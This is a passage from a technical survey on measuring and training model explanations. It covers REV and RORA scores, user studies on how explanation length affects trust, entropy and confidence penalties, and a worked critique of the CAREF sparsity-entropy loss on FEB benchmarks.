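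A sparsity penalty makes this omission more likely, because training removes the "not" unless keeping it improves the prediction. ERASER's sufficiency score wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures whether the rationale is enough for the model to make its prediction.

### Measuring the information in a free-text explanation

A free-text explanation can summarize, so it can be much shorter than a tenth of a review. The five-word explanation "The reviewer hated the film" would have told the crowd workers everything they needed for their task. But it only restates the label, so it has to score low on any useful measure of informativeness.

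The simplest measure fails this test. It compares the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer with and without the explanation. *Chart-RVR* (2025) used it to assess reasoning about charts and found that chains of thought from a model without special training made the correct answer less probable. REV, the measure introduced earlier, replaces the question in this comparison with a vacuous sentence that already combines the question and the answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question asks where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the vacuous sentence says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The probabilities below, all for the answer "refrigerator", are invented.

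| Explanation | Probability with the question | Simple gain | Probability with the vacuous sentence | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | – | 0.80 | – |
| "Mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator." | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Cold slows the growth that spoils food." | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The simple gain for the restatement is log(0.80/0.40), or 0.69, which is higher than the real explanation's. Under REV, the restatement gains nothing because the vacuous sentence already supplies the same information. The real explanation scores log(0.95/0.80), or 0.17.

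On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, human-written explanations had an average REV score of 0.79, which corresponds to multiplying the answer's probability by about 2.2. Explanations that a model wrote after choosing its own answer scored 0.58. People who judged 230 of the questions ranked the sources of explanations in the same order as their REV scores. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, even the human-written explanations scored only 0.08, because most follow a template such as "A implies B".

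REV doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a less accurate model can score just as well. Chen and colleagues found similar average scores for chains of thought from two large models, 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

The vacuous sentence can also spoil the measurement, because it contains the answer. If an evaluation model learns to read the answer from that sentence and gives the answer a probability of 0.99, the highest possible REV score is 0.01, even for an excellent explanation. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that REV could then reward restatement after all. They compared REV with their own measure, RORA, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

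| Explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The vacuous sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

RORA starts with a small model that predicts the answer from the explanation alone. The words this model relies on most, such as "True", probably leak the answer. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. The evaluation model trains on all the versions and is penalized for relying on the words that differ, much as invariant rationalization penalizes reliance on a spurious cue. For explanations written by four language models, RORA's ranking matched human ratings, while REV's was almost the reverse.

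These measures can show how much information an explanation carries, but there is less evidence about how that amount changes as a given explanation gets shorter. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between usable information and average explanation length across seven datasets, but two of the datasets are largely responsible for it. Film-review sentences had short explanations and a score of −0.222, school mathematics problems scored 0.178, and the other five datasets scored between −0.002 and 0.005. Mathematics problems probably need longer explanations, but lengthening an explanation of a film review wouldn't necessarily make it more informative.

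An explanation's content seems to matter more than its fluency. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model used different explanations to predict another model's answers. Among explanations built from the parts of the input that mattered most to the answer, those that used whole sentences helped most. Rewriting the evidence as more fluent prose added very little.

A language model used in place of a human reader may not need the explanation, however. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested how well language models could predict a classifier's answers. On several datasets, they were right more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the class names. In one comparison, the average score was 0.712 whether the explanation for the class "dentist" listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" or "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor". So a score that stays the same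 when an explanation gets shorter doesn't prove that the explanation kept its information.

### Length, confidence and trust

Experiments show that a longer explanation can make readers more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on explanation length in which 179 people each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

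People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length affected confidence than if it didn't. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and his co-authors measured this as the probability that someone rates a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses, a difference small enough to be chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

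Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to judge the content of the explanations. They scored 51% on multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help, while GPT-3.5 alone scored 52%. The extra text may have reassured them regardless of its content.

Explanations seem to reach their full effect on decisions at a short length. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) asked people to choose a route with advice from an AI system. The explanations were in Japanese and had 50, 100 (about 50 English words), 300 or 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but there was no difference between 100, 300 and 1,000. Length didn't affect ratings of trust. This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, but choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, while Steyvers and his co-authors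 asked for the probability that a factual answer was right.

Shortening an explanation may do little to reduce the excess trust it causes. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, with recommendations from an AI system. Some saw no reasoning, some saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument, and some saw a brief version with only the first. In the second half, participants could also see a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the system couldn't see. They agreed with the system's recommendations 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. When the personality rating became available, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning, 16.2 with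 brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared full reasoning with a summary on difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants were school leavers who could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each of the five conditions had 25 people, who judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The rejection rates below are calculated from the other two columns.

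| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

People judged more answers correctly with the full reasoning than with the summary because they accepted more answers, including slightly more wrong ones. With 200 judgements in each condition, the four-point difference in accuracy could be chance. People rejected the largest share of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, so an explanation's content may matter more here than its length.

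*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which people noticed wrong conclusions most often in medium-length responses. The researchers gave 24 people 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a model's analysis and conclusion totalling 42 to 150 words. Seven of the conclusions were wrong. The estimated chance of noticing a wrong one was 25% for short responses, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. This is weak evidence for an ideal length, because the 95% intervals overlap (13% to 42% for short responses and 36% to 71% for medium ones) and each estimate depends on only a few questions. The researchers also changed only the conclusions to introduce errors, so readers could find them by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the analysis. An error in the middle of the reasoning might need a longer explanation to expose it.

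### Deciding and checking

The best length depends on what the reader has to do. Someone deciding whether to follow a suggested route needs the main reason for it, and about 50 words may be enough. Someone checking a calculation needs to see the step where a mistake would show, which a summary can leave out.

Whether people check at all depends partly on how much effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh that effort against the benefit. In its experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the task was hard enough for the explanation to save them work, and more when the explanation was hard to understand. By this account, shortening an explanation helps when it makes checking easier and does harm when it removes the content people would check.

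Explanations did help people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which tests reasoning and reading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 48.5% correctly when they saw only the model's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. The model alone scored 60%, so participants who saw explanations must have corrected some of its errors, though they corrected fewer than half. LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to test an argument, unlike the specialist questions that Steyvers and his co-authors used.

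How easy an explanation is to read is a poor guide to how easy it is to check. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), which also used DeepSeek R1, readers rated their understanding at 4.55 on average for summaries and 3.46 for the raw reasoning. But Palod and colleagues found no clear advantage for summaries when people had to judge the answers.

Layout can make a long explanation easier to check without removing anything. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged the reasoning correctly 73.5% of the time when they read it as an ordinary chain of thought and 85.6% when they explored it as an interactive graph. They found the exact step with the error 66.1% of the time with the chain and 85.2% with the graph.

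Repetition can help readers find errors. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that chains of thought were too long and repetitive, and wanted concise versions with the assumptions highlighted. But one of them looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself, treating repetition as a sign that it was struggling. Training that removes repetition would remove this clue, but not necessarily the mistake. Repetition may also slow readers less than it seems to. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeating terms in a set of rules had little effect on how long people took to use it.

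How much detail helps also depends on the reader's expertise. Palod and colleagues found that the full reasoning and its summary helped most when people were familiar with a problem, while arguments on both sides helped most when they couldn't solve it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight specialists used an AI system to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Six preferred a medium level of detail, two wanted more, and none chose the brief version. A length penalty in training applies the same trade-off to every reader, so a model that serves both specialists and casual users would need a way to adjust length after training.

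## What does an entropy penalty do to a model that writes its explanation?

A model that explains an answer in its own words picks each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. An entropy penalty acts on how spread out that distribution is, rather than on the length of a mask, which such a model doesn't have.

### Entropy as a number of options

The entropy of a next-token distribution $p$ is

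$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. Taking $\exp(H)$ turns it into an effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, call this quantity distributional perplexity.

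Suppose only four words can follow "The reviewer calls the film". If each has a probability of 0.25, the effective number of options is 4. If "horrendous" has 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, it is about 2.6. If "horrendous" has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, it is about 1.2. Counting the possible words would always give 4.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, put the simple count and the effective number on one scale:

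$$S_\alpha(p) = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $p_i^{\alpha}$ approaches 1 for every non-zero $p_i$, so the formula approaches the number of tokens with non-zero probability. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches $\exp(H)$. Higher values of $\alpha$ give improbable tokens less influence.

| Probabilities | α = 0 (count) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (entropy) | α = 2 |
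|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Sparsity and entropy are formally linked through the count at $\alpha = 0$. This count works like an L0 penalty, which counts the non-zero entries in a mask, and entropy is a smoother version of it. The smoother version is necessary because language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero. For the Qwen2.5 models in these experiments, the count would be 151,936 at every step, the size of the whole vocabulary, and training would have nothing to reduce.

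However, the penalty on a mask counts the words in the explanation, while an entropy penalty measures how many words could plausibly have come next. So a model with only one plausible word at every step could still write a very long explanation.

Entropy can measure brevity if the distribution covers the parts of the explanation itself. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2021) uses it this way for classifiers that explain themselves with logic formulas about concepts, such as a bird's black bill. The network gives each concept a share of relevance, and the shares add up to one. The loss includes the entropy of these shares, and the formula leaves out any concept with less than half the share of the top one. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give a formula with one concept, and four equal shares would give one with four. Barbiero et al. found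 that the entropy penalty pushed the scores of irrelevant concepts to zero, whereas an L1 penalty didn't shrink them enough.

### Two penalties with opposite signs

Adding $\lambda H$ to the loss gives an entropy penalty, which sharpens the distribution by moving probability towards the most likely tokens. Subtracting $\lambda H$ gives a confidence penalty, which flattens the distribution. Both are called "entropy regularization", so readers can't tell from the name which one a paper uses.

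The sharpening version goes back at least to 2004, when Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio reduced the entropy of a classifier's predictions on unlabelled data. This assumes that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) used the flattening version to discourage a network from putting all its probability on one answer, because a network that does so has often memorized its training data.

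The gradient shows what each penalty does to individual tokens. A network first gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The effect of token $i$'s logit $z_i$ on the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H).$$

The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's logit is negative for tokens with a probability above $\exp(-H)$, which is one divided by the effective number of options, and positive for tokens below it. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39. An entropy penalty therefore raises the logit of the first token and lowers the other three, and a confidence penalty does the reverse. The derivative doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so an entropy penalty reinforces tokens above the threshold whether they are right or wrong.

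Training balances either penalty against the task loss. Suppose that, at a certain point in the training explanations, the next word is "because" 70% of the time and "since" 30%. Ordinary training would give "because" a probability of 0.70. An entropy penalty with a weight of 0.5 would raise this to 0.81, and a confidence penalty with the same weight would lower it to 0.64. An entropy penalty with a weight of 8 would make one of the words almost certain. At that weight, a model that started with a strong preference for "since" could get stuck there, giving "because" a probability of only 0.02 although the training examples favour it.

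### What sharpening and flattening do to the text

Sharpening most directly makes a model write the same explanation more often across samples. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, the model picks it at every step 12% of the time. If sharpening raises the probability to 0.98, the model does so 67% of the time. Flattening makes the wording more varied, but also produces more words that don't fit. If a program always picks the most likely token, neither sharpening nor flattening changes its output unless training changes which token is most likely.

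Pereyra and his co-authors found that flattening a model's predictions with a confidence penalty reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.7 on unfamiliar text in a standard language-modelling test. The penalty also raised a translation score from 21.2 to 22.5, but the gain disappeared when they added dropout, another method of preventing memorization. These scores measure prediction and translation quality, so they don't show whether a flattened model would write longer explanations.

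There is more evidence about sharpening. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model to lower its entropy at each token of solutions it had written itself, without giving it any correct answers. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 40.2%, close to the 42.1% it reached through reinforcement learning with correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps, and finds that the method amplifies tokens that already have a high probability.

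The gains depend on what the model can already do. When Agarwal and his co-authors repeated the experiment with a Llama model that was weaker at mathematics, its average score rose only from 19.6% to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning with correct answers raised it to 25.6%. On a test of predicting people's individual values, where a model's confidence is a poor guide to the truth, a Qwen model's score rose only from 65.9% to 66.0%.

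Sharpening also changes which words a model uses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded models for certainty and counted transitional words such as "but", "wait", "because" and "since" in their solutions to mathematics problems. These words tend to come where the text could continue in several ways, so entropy is often high there. In one Qwen model, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 training steps. In another, Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.007 to 0.003.

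The responses also became shorter, which helped at first. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-3B gave 492 of about 500 answers in the required format, up from 429, because it reached an answer more often. The number of correct answers, regardless of format, hardly changed, going from 291 to 289. After 40 steps it had fallen to 261 or 235 (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Some other runs collapsed, with a sudden drop in response length. Zhang and his co-authors conclude that sharpening first reduces a model's hesitation and then makes it overconfident in its first idea.

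Shortening an explanation this way can help or harm it. Removing "wait" may remove a false start, but "because" and "since" often introduce the reasons that a reader wants. Agarwal and his co-authors give an example from a related method, which lowers entropy while the model writes, without retraining it. The method produced a correct program that was more concise than the original but left out comments, which explain the code to people. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

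### Adding an entropy penalty to supervised fine-tuning

Dhanakshirur and his co-authors argue that ordinary fine-tuning needs an entropy penalty when a problem has several correct solutions. The training data usually contain only one of them. The standard loss depends only on that solution's probability, not on how the model divides the rest between other correct solutions and wrong ones.

Their proof uses a problem with two correct answers and one wrong answer. The training example shows one of the correct answers, picked at random. The table compares two models, and the last column uses a penalty weight of 2.

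| Model | Shown answer | Other correct answer | Wrong answer | Loss | Entropy | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Memorizer | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 2.27 |

Ordinary training picks the memorizer, which is wrong a quarter of the time. Training with an entropy penalty picks the even split once the penalty's weight exceeds about 1.08. But low entropy doesn't guarantee correctness. A model that gave 0.9 to the shown answer and 0.1 to the wrong one would have lower loss and entropy than the even split, but would still be wrong a tenth of the time.

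Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that a penalty based on $S_\alpha$ leads to the right kind of model as the number of examples grows, provided that $\lambda$ keeps rising and $\alpha$ falls towards 0. Their proof also assumes that every non-zero probability is above some minimum. In the main experiments they use ordinary entropy with a fixed weight, which the proof doesn't cover. For a solution with $T$ tokens, the loss is

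$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the solution and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

To test this, they fine-tuned two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tested them on 500. One version learned from solutions with a chain of thought, and the other learned to give only the final number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

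| Penalty weight | With a chain of thought | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 53.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 55.4 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 5.6 |

The penalty raised accuracy by up to 9.04 percentage points when the model wrote a chain of thought. When the model gave only answers, the small early gains could be chance, and the strongest weight lowered accuracy by 5.60 points, half of the model's accuracy. The researchers had predicted that the penalty wouldn't help with answers only, because each problem has just one correct final number, which leaves no other correct solutions to protect.

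That explains the lack of a gain better than it explains the loss. The answer-only model also had to guess more because it couldn't work through the problem first, and making a model more confident in a poor guess doesn't improve the guess. The comparison therefore varies both the number of acceptable outputs and the reliability of the model's confidence, so it can't separate their effects.

The best weight also varied between tasks. On short programming problems, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.1% at a weight of 1 and fell back to 53.8% at a weight of 6. On harder mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 47.2% at a weight of 4.

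A further test on GSM8K varied $\alpha$ at a weight of 8. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 all gave between 57% and 58%, compared with 47.2% without a penalty, but 0.25 gave only 18.8% and 0.1 gave 44.8%. The penalties nearest to a simple count of options therefore worked worst, even though the proof relies on moving towards that count. The researchers don't know why the run at 0.25 collapsed.

The paper gives the maximum output lengths for these experiments, such as 512 tokens for GSM8K solutions, but not the actual lengths. It scores the final answer without judging the reasoning. The results are good evidence that an entropy penalty can make a small model more accurate, but they aren't evidence that it makes explanations shorter or better.

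### Why entropy doesn't measure length

In supervised fine-tuning, the training example fixes the number of tokens, so the entropy penalty doesn't fall when the model's own explanations get shorter. The penalty can change their length only indirectly, for example through the token that ends the text. It makes that token more probable where it is already the likely choice and less probable where it is an unlikely one, so the model may stop earlier or later.

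Reinforcement learning scores texts the model has written, so length can affect the score, but an entropy penalty can still favour the longer text. The table compares a concise explanation, the same explanation with predictable padding, and a loop that repeats one phrase. The numbers are invented, but a phrase does become easier to predict once a model starts repeating it.

| Text | Tokens | Total entropy | Mean entropy |
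|---|---|---|---|
| Concise explanation, 0.5 per token | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus 20 tokens of padding at 0.05 each | 40 | 11 | 0.275 |
| Loop, 0.05 per token | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |

The loop is five times as long as the concise explanation but has half the total entropy and a tenth of the mean, so a penalty on either quantity would favour the loop. The loop could grow to 200 tokens before its total matched that of the concise explanation, and its mean would stay lower at any length. Padding raises the total slightly but lowers the mean, so a penalty on the mean rewards padding. Both penalties are in use. Agarwal et al. sum the entropies in their reinforcement learning experiments, and Zhang et al. average them.

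Total entropy measures how many different texts a model might write, not how long they are. A model whose total entropy averages 10 nats is in effect choosing among about 22,000 equally likely texts. At 5 nats, it is choosing among about 148, but each of those could still be a hundred tokens long.

Kang and his co-authors found a related problem when they used certainty to choose between responses to mathematics problems. They scored each response by the average log-probability of its tokens, which is high when the tokens were predictable to the model. This score disproportionately favoured responses that contained no answer.

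Entropy and length can still go together in practice. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) found in *PEAR* that reasoning models with higher mean entropy tended to write longer responses, and that a reward based on entropy shortened responses by 37.8% to 59.4%. Much of the entropy in those responses came from exploring different approaches, so reducing it also removed text. Their reward also gave no credit for low entropy to a response that looped without a correct answer, which removed the easiest way to satisfy the penalty without writing less.

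## What happens when sparsity and entropy share one fine-tuning loss?

A penalty on selected words needs a mask, and an entropy penalty doesn't count words. *CAREF* (Nithisopa and Panboonyuen, 2026) combines sparsity and entropy in one loss for models that write an answer and a free-text explanation. Their idea is that an explanation is more likely to reflect the model's decision when the model's predictions depend on a small, stable set of tokens. CAREF stands for Calibration-Aware Regularization for Explanation Faithfulness, where calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

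### Three terms

The full objective is

$$L_{\text{CAREF}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{SCED}} L_{\text{SCED}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, also called cross-entropy, and the two λs are penalty weights. The last term is

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \big(\log |V| - H_t\big),$$

where $t$ is a position in the text, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position $t$. Adding this term to the loss has the same effect as subtracting entropy. It is therefore a confidence penalty, which rewards the model for spreading out its word choices. (Nithisopa and Panboonyuen use "entropy penalty" for terms that flatten a distribution, the opposite of the usage here.)

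The new term is the Sparsity-Calibrated Entropic Divergence, or SCED:

$$L_{\text{SCED}} = \sum_t \sum_v \left| P_{t,v} \log \frac{P_{t,v}}{U_v} \right|^{\alpha} (1 - P_{t,v})^{\beta}.$$

Here $P_{t,v}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $U_v$ is the equal share $1/|V|$. The expression between the bars is one token's contribution to the KL term, which sums over the vocabulary to $\log |V| - H_t$. The bars remove the sign, which is negative for tokens with less than an equal share. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more large contributions count than small ones. With $\alpha = 2$, a contribution twice as large counts four times as much. The factor $(1-P)^\beta$ reduces the penalty most for high-probability tokens. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the penalty by 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and by 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1.

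"Sparsity" here means that few tokens are likely to come next at each step. This differs from sparsity in rationales, which means selecting few words from the input. The model can't reduce SCED by writing less, because the training text fixes the number of positions in the sum, as it does for an entropy penalty. Unlike sparsemax, SCED never sets a probability to exactly zero.

### Trying the formula on four tokens

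With a vocabulary of four tokens, an equal share is 0.25. The table gives the penalty for one position, before any weighting.

| Probabilities | SCED, α = 2, β = 1 | SCED, α = 1, β = 0 | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.322 | 0.054 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.996 | 0.446 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.412 | 1.219 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

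With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, SCED is zero when the distribution is even, because every logarithm is zero, and when one token is certain, because $1 - P$ is zero. If the other three tokens share the remaining probability equally, the penalty peaks when the top token's probability is about 0.78. SCED pushes the model towards an even spread below that point and towards certainty above it. The KL term always pushes towards an even spread, so the two penalties work against each other once the model is fairly confident.

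The KL term differs from SCED with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, although Nithisopa and Panboonyuen present it as that special case. In the third row of the table, the top token contributes 0.721 to the KL term and the other three contribute −0.275 between them, for a total of 0.446. SCED removes the minus signs, so its total is 0.996. The two agree only when no token has a probability strictly between zero and an equal share.

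Nithisopa and Panboonyuen also argue that $(1-P)^\beta$ concentrates the penalty on improbable tokens, which should stop the model from spreading probability over irrelevant words. The factor does reduce the penalty on the top token, but squaring shifts the penalty towards that token much more strongly. In the third row, the top token accounts for 0.156 of the total penalty of 0.179.

The problem is clearer with a real vocabulary, such as the roughly 32,000 tokens of Flan-T5, the model in the experiments. Suppose the model gives the best next word a probability of 0.7. If it gives the remaining 0.3 to one reasonable alternative, such as "since" instead of "because", SCED with the same exponents is about 20.0. If it spreads the 0.3 evenly over the whole vocabulary, SCED is only about 14.7, because each token's share is tiny and squaring it makes it negligible. At these settings, the penalty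 is therefore higher for one sensible synonym than for the same probability spread over random words.

The size of these numbers also matters, because the next-token loss for a word with probability 0.7 is only 0.36. Suppose $\lambda_{\text{SCED}}$ is 0.05, $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.1, the training text always continues with the same word, and the model spreads the remaining probability evenly. The total loss is lowest when that word is almost certain, but it has another local minimum at a probability of about 0.38. Between 0.38 and 0.64, the loss rises as the word becomes more probable, so training would lower the probability of a correct word that started at 0.5 to about 0.38 and keep it there.

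This probably didn't happen often in the experiments, since accuracy held up. Flan-T5 may have given most of the right words a high probability from the start, or the actual settings may have been milder. It's hard to tell which, because Nithisopa and Panboonyuen chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda_{\text{SCED}}$ with a search on validation data, but their list of settings omits the chosen values. The list also includes two weights, $\lambda_{\text{ent}} = 0.1$ and $\lambda_{\text{sparse}} = 0.05$, that don't appear in the formula.

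### Learning to explain from 48 examples

The experiments follow the protocol of FEB, the Few Explanations Benchmark. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues designed it in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021) for models that learn to answer and explain from very little data. Each run trains on 48 examples and evaluates on 350, and the final score is an average over 60 random splits. The model learns to write its answer, then the word "because", then an explanation, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer.

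CAREF uses four datasets. Two of them, ECQA's common-sense questions and e-SNLI's sentence pairs, appeared earlier. The third is ComVE, in which the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences. The fourth is CoS-E, an older collection of explanations for common-sense questions. Marasović and colleagues left CoS-E out of FEB because they considered it too noisy, and used a dataset of offensive posts instead.

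nBERT, which builds on BERTScore, measures explanation quality. BERTScore uses a neural network to compare a generated explanation with a human-written one, and gives credit for words with similar meanings as well as for exact matches. FEB uses BERTScore because an earlier comparison of ten automatic measures found that it agreed best with human ratings of plausibility, although the correlation was still weak. An explanation gets zero if the model's answer is wrong, on the grounds that an explanation of a wrong answer should be wrong too. An empty explanation also gets zero.

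Under this rule, nBERT can rise even if the explanations don't improve. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly and its explanations for those questions have an average BERTScore of 90 out of 100, its nBERT is 72. If it then answers 90% correctly with explanations of the same quality, its nBERT is 81. Dividing nBERT by accuracy gives the average BERTScore among correct answers, which is 90 in both cases.

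Even this average needs careful reading, because it varies very little. On e-SNLI, Marasović and colleagues tested T5 models with 200 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Dividing each model's nBERT by its accuracy gives 90.0 for the smaller model and 90.5 for the larger one. Human ratings of plausibility, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 16.7 and 41.6. A half-point difference in the score can therefore accompany a large difference in quality, but readers can't tell how large from the score alone.

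### Sparse fine-tuning is something else

Researchers also use "sparse" to describe fine-tuning that changes only some of a model's parameters. Solano, Sanni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SPARSEFIT* on models that write explanations, mainly to save computation. They added no penalty to the loss, so their method does not reward short explanations or concentrated word choices.

They compared 62 ways of choosing which parameters of a T5 model to update. One was to update only the query parameters, which are part of the attention mechanism and help determine which other tokens each token draws information from. These make up about 6.8% of the model. Averaged over FEB's four datasets, this gave 70.0% accuracy and an nBERT of 63.1, compared with 73.3% and 67.7 for updating every parameter.

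When Solano and colleagues updated only the normalization layers, about 0.02% of the parameters, the model wrote labels without explanations. It scored 86.6% on e-SNLI, but its nBERT was 0.0. The researchers suggest that the model fell back on its earlier training, which had included a similar task with labels but no explanations.

CAREF's best version, CAREF-AQ, uses the SCED penalty and updates only the query parameters, 6.43% of the total. Only a comparison that keeps the updated parameters the same can separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of this parameter sparsity.

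### The results with and without the penalties

Nithisopa and Panboonyuen made that comparison. The table shows query-only fine-tuning without and with the extra terms. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Accuracy | nBERT | nBERT ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 84.52 → 84.59 | 73.43 → 74.42 | 86.9 → 88.0 |
| ECQA | 90.28 → 88.93 | 80.87 → 80.31 | 89.6 → 90.3 |
| ComVE | 93.90 → 94.16 | 85.82 → 87.29 | 91.4 → 92.7 |
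| e-SNLI | 87.05 → 88.48 | 79.79 → 81.97 | 91.7 → 92.6 |
| Mean | 88.94 → 89.04 | 79.98 → 81.00 | 89.9 → 90.9 |

Mean accuracy rose by 0.10 percentage points and mean nBERT by 1.02. Scores typically varied by one or two points between splits. If those one- or two-point figures are standard deviations, as in Solano and colleagues' tables, the accuracy gain could easily be due to chance, but the nBERT gain is too large for that.

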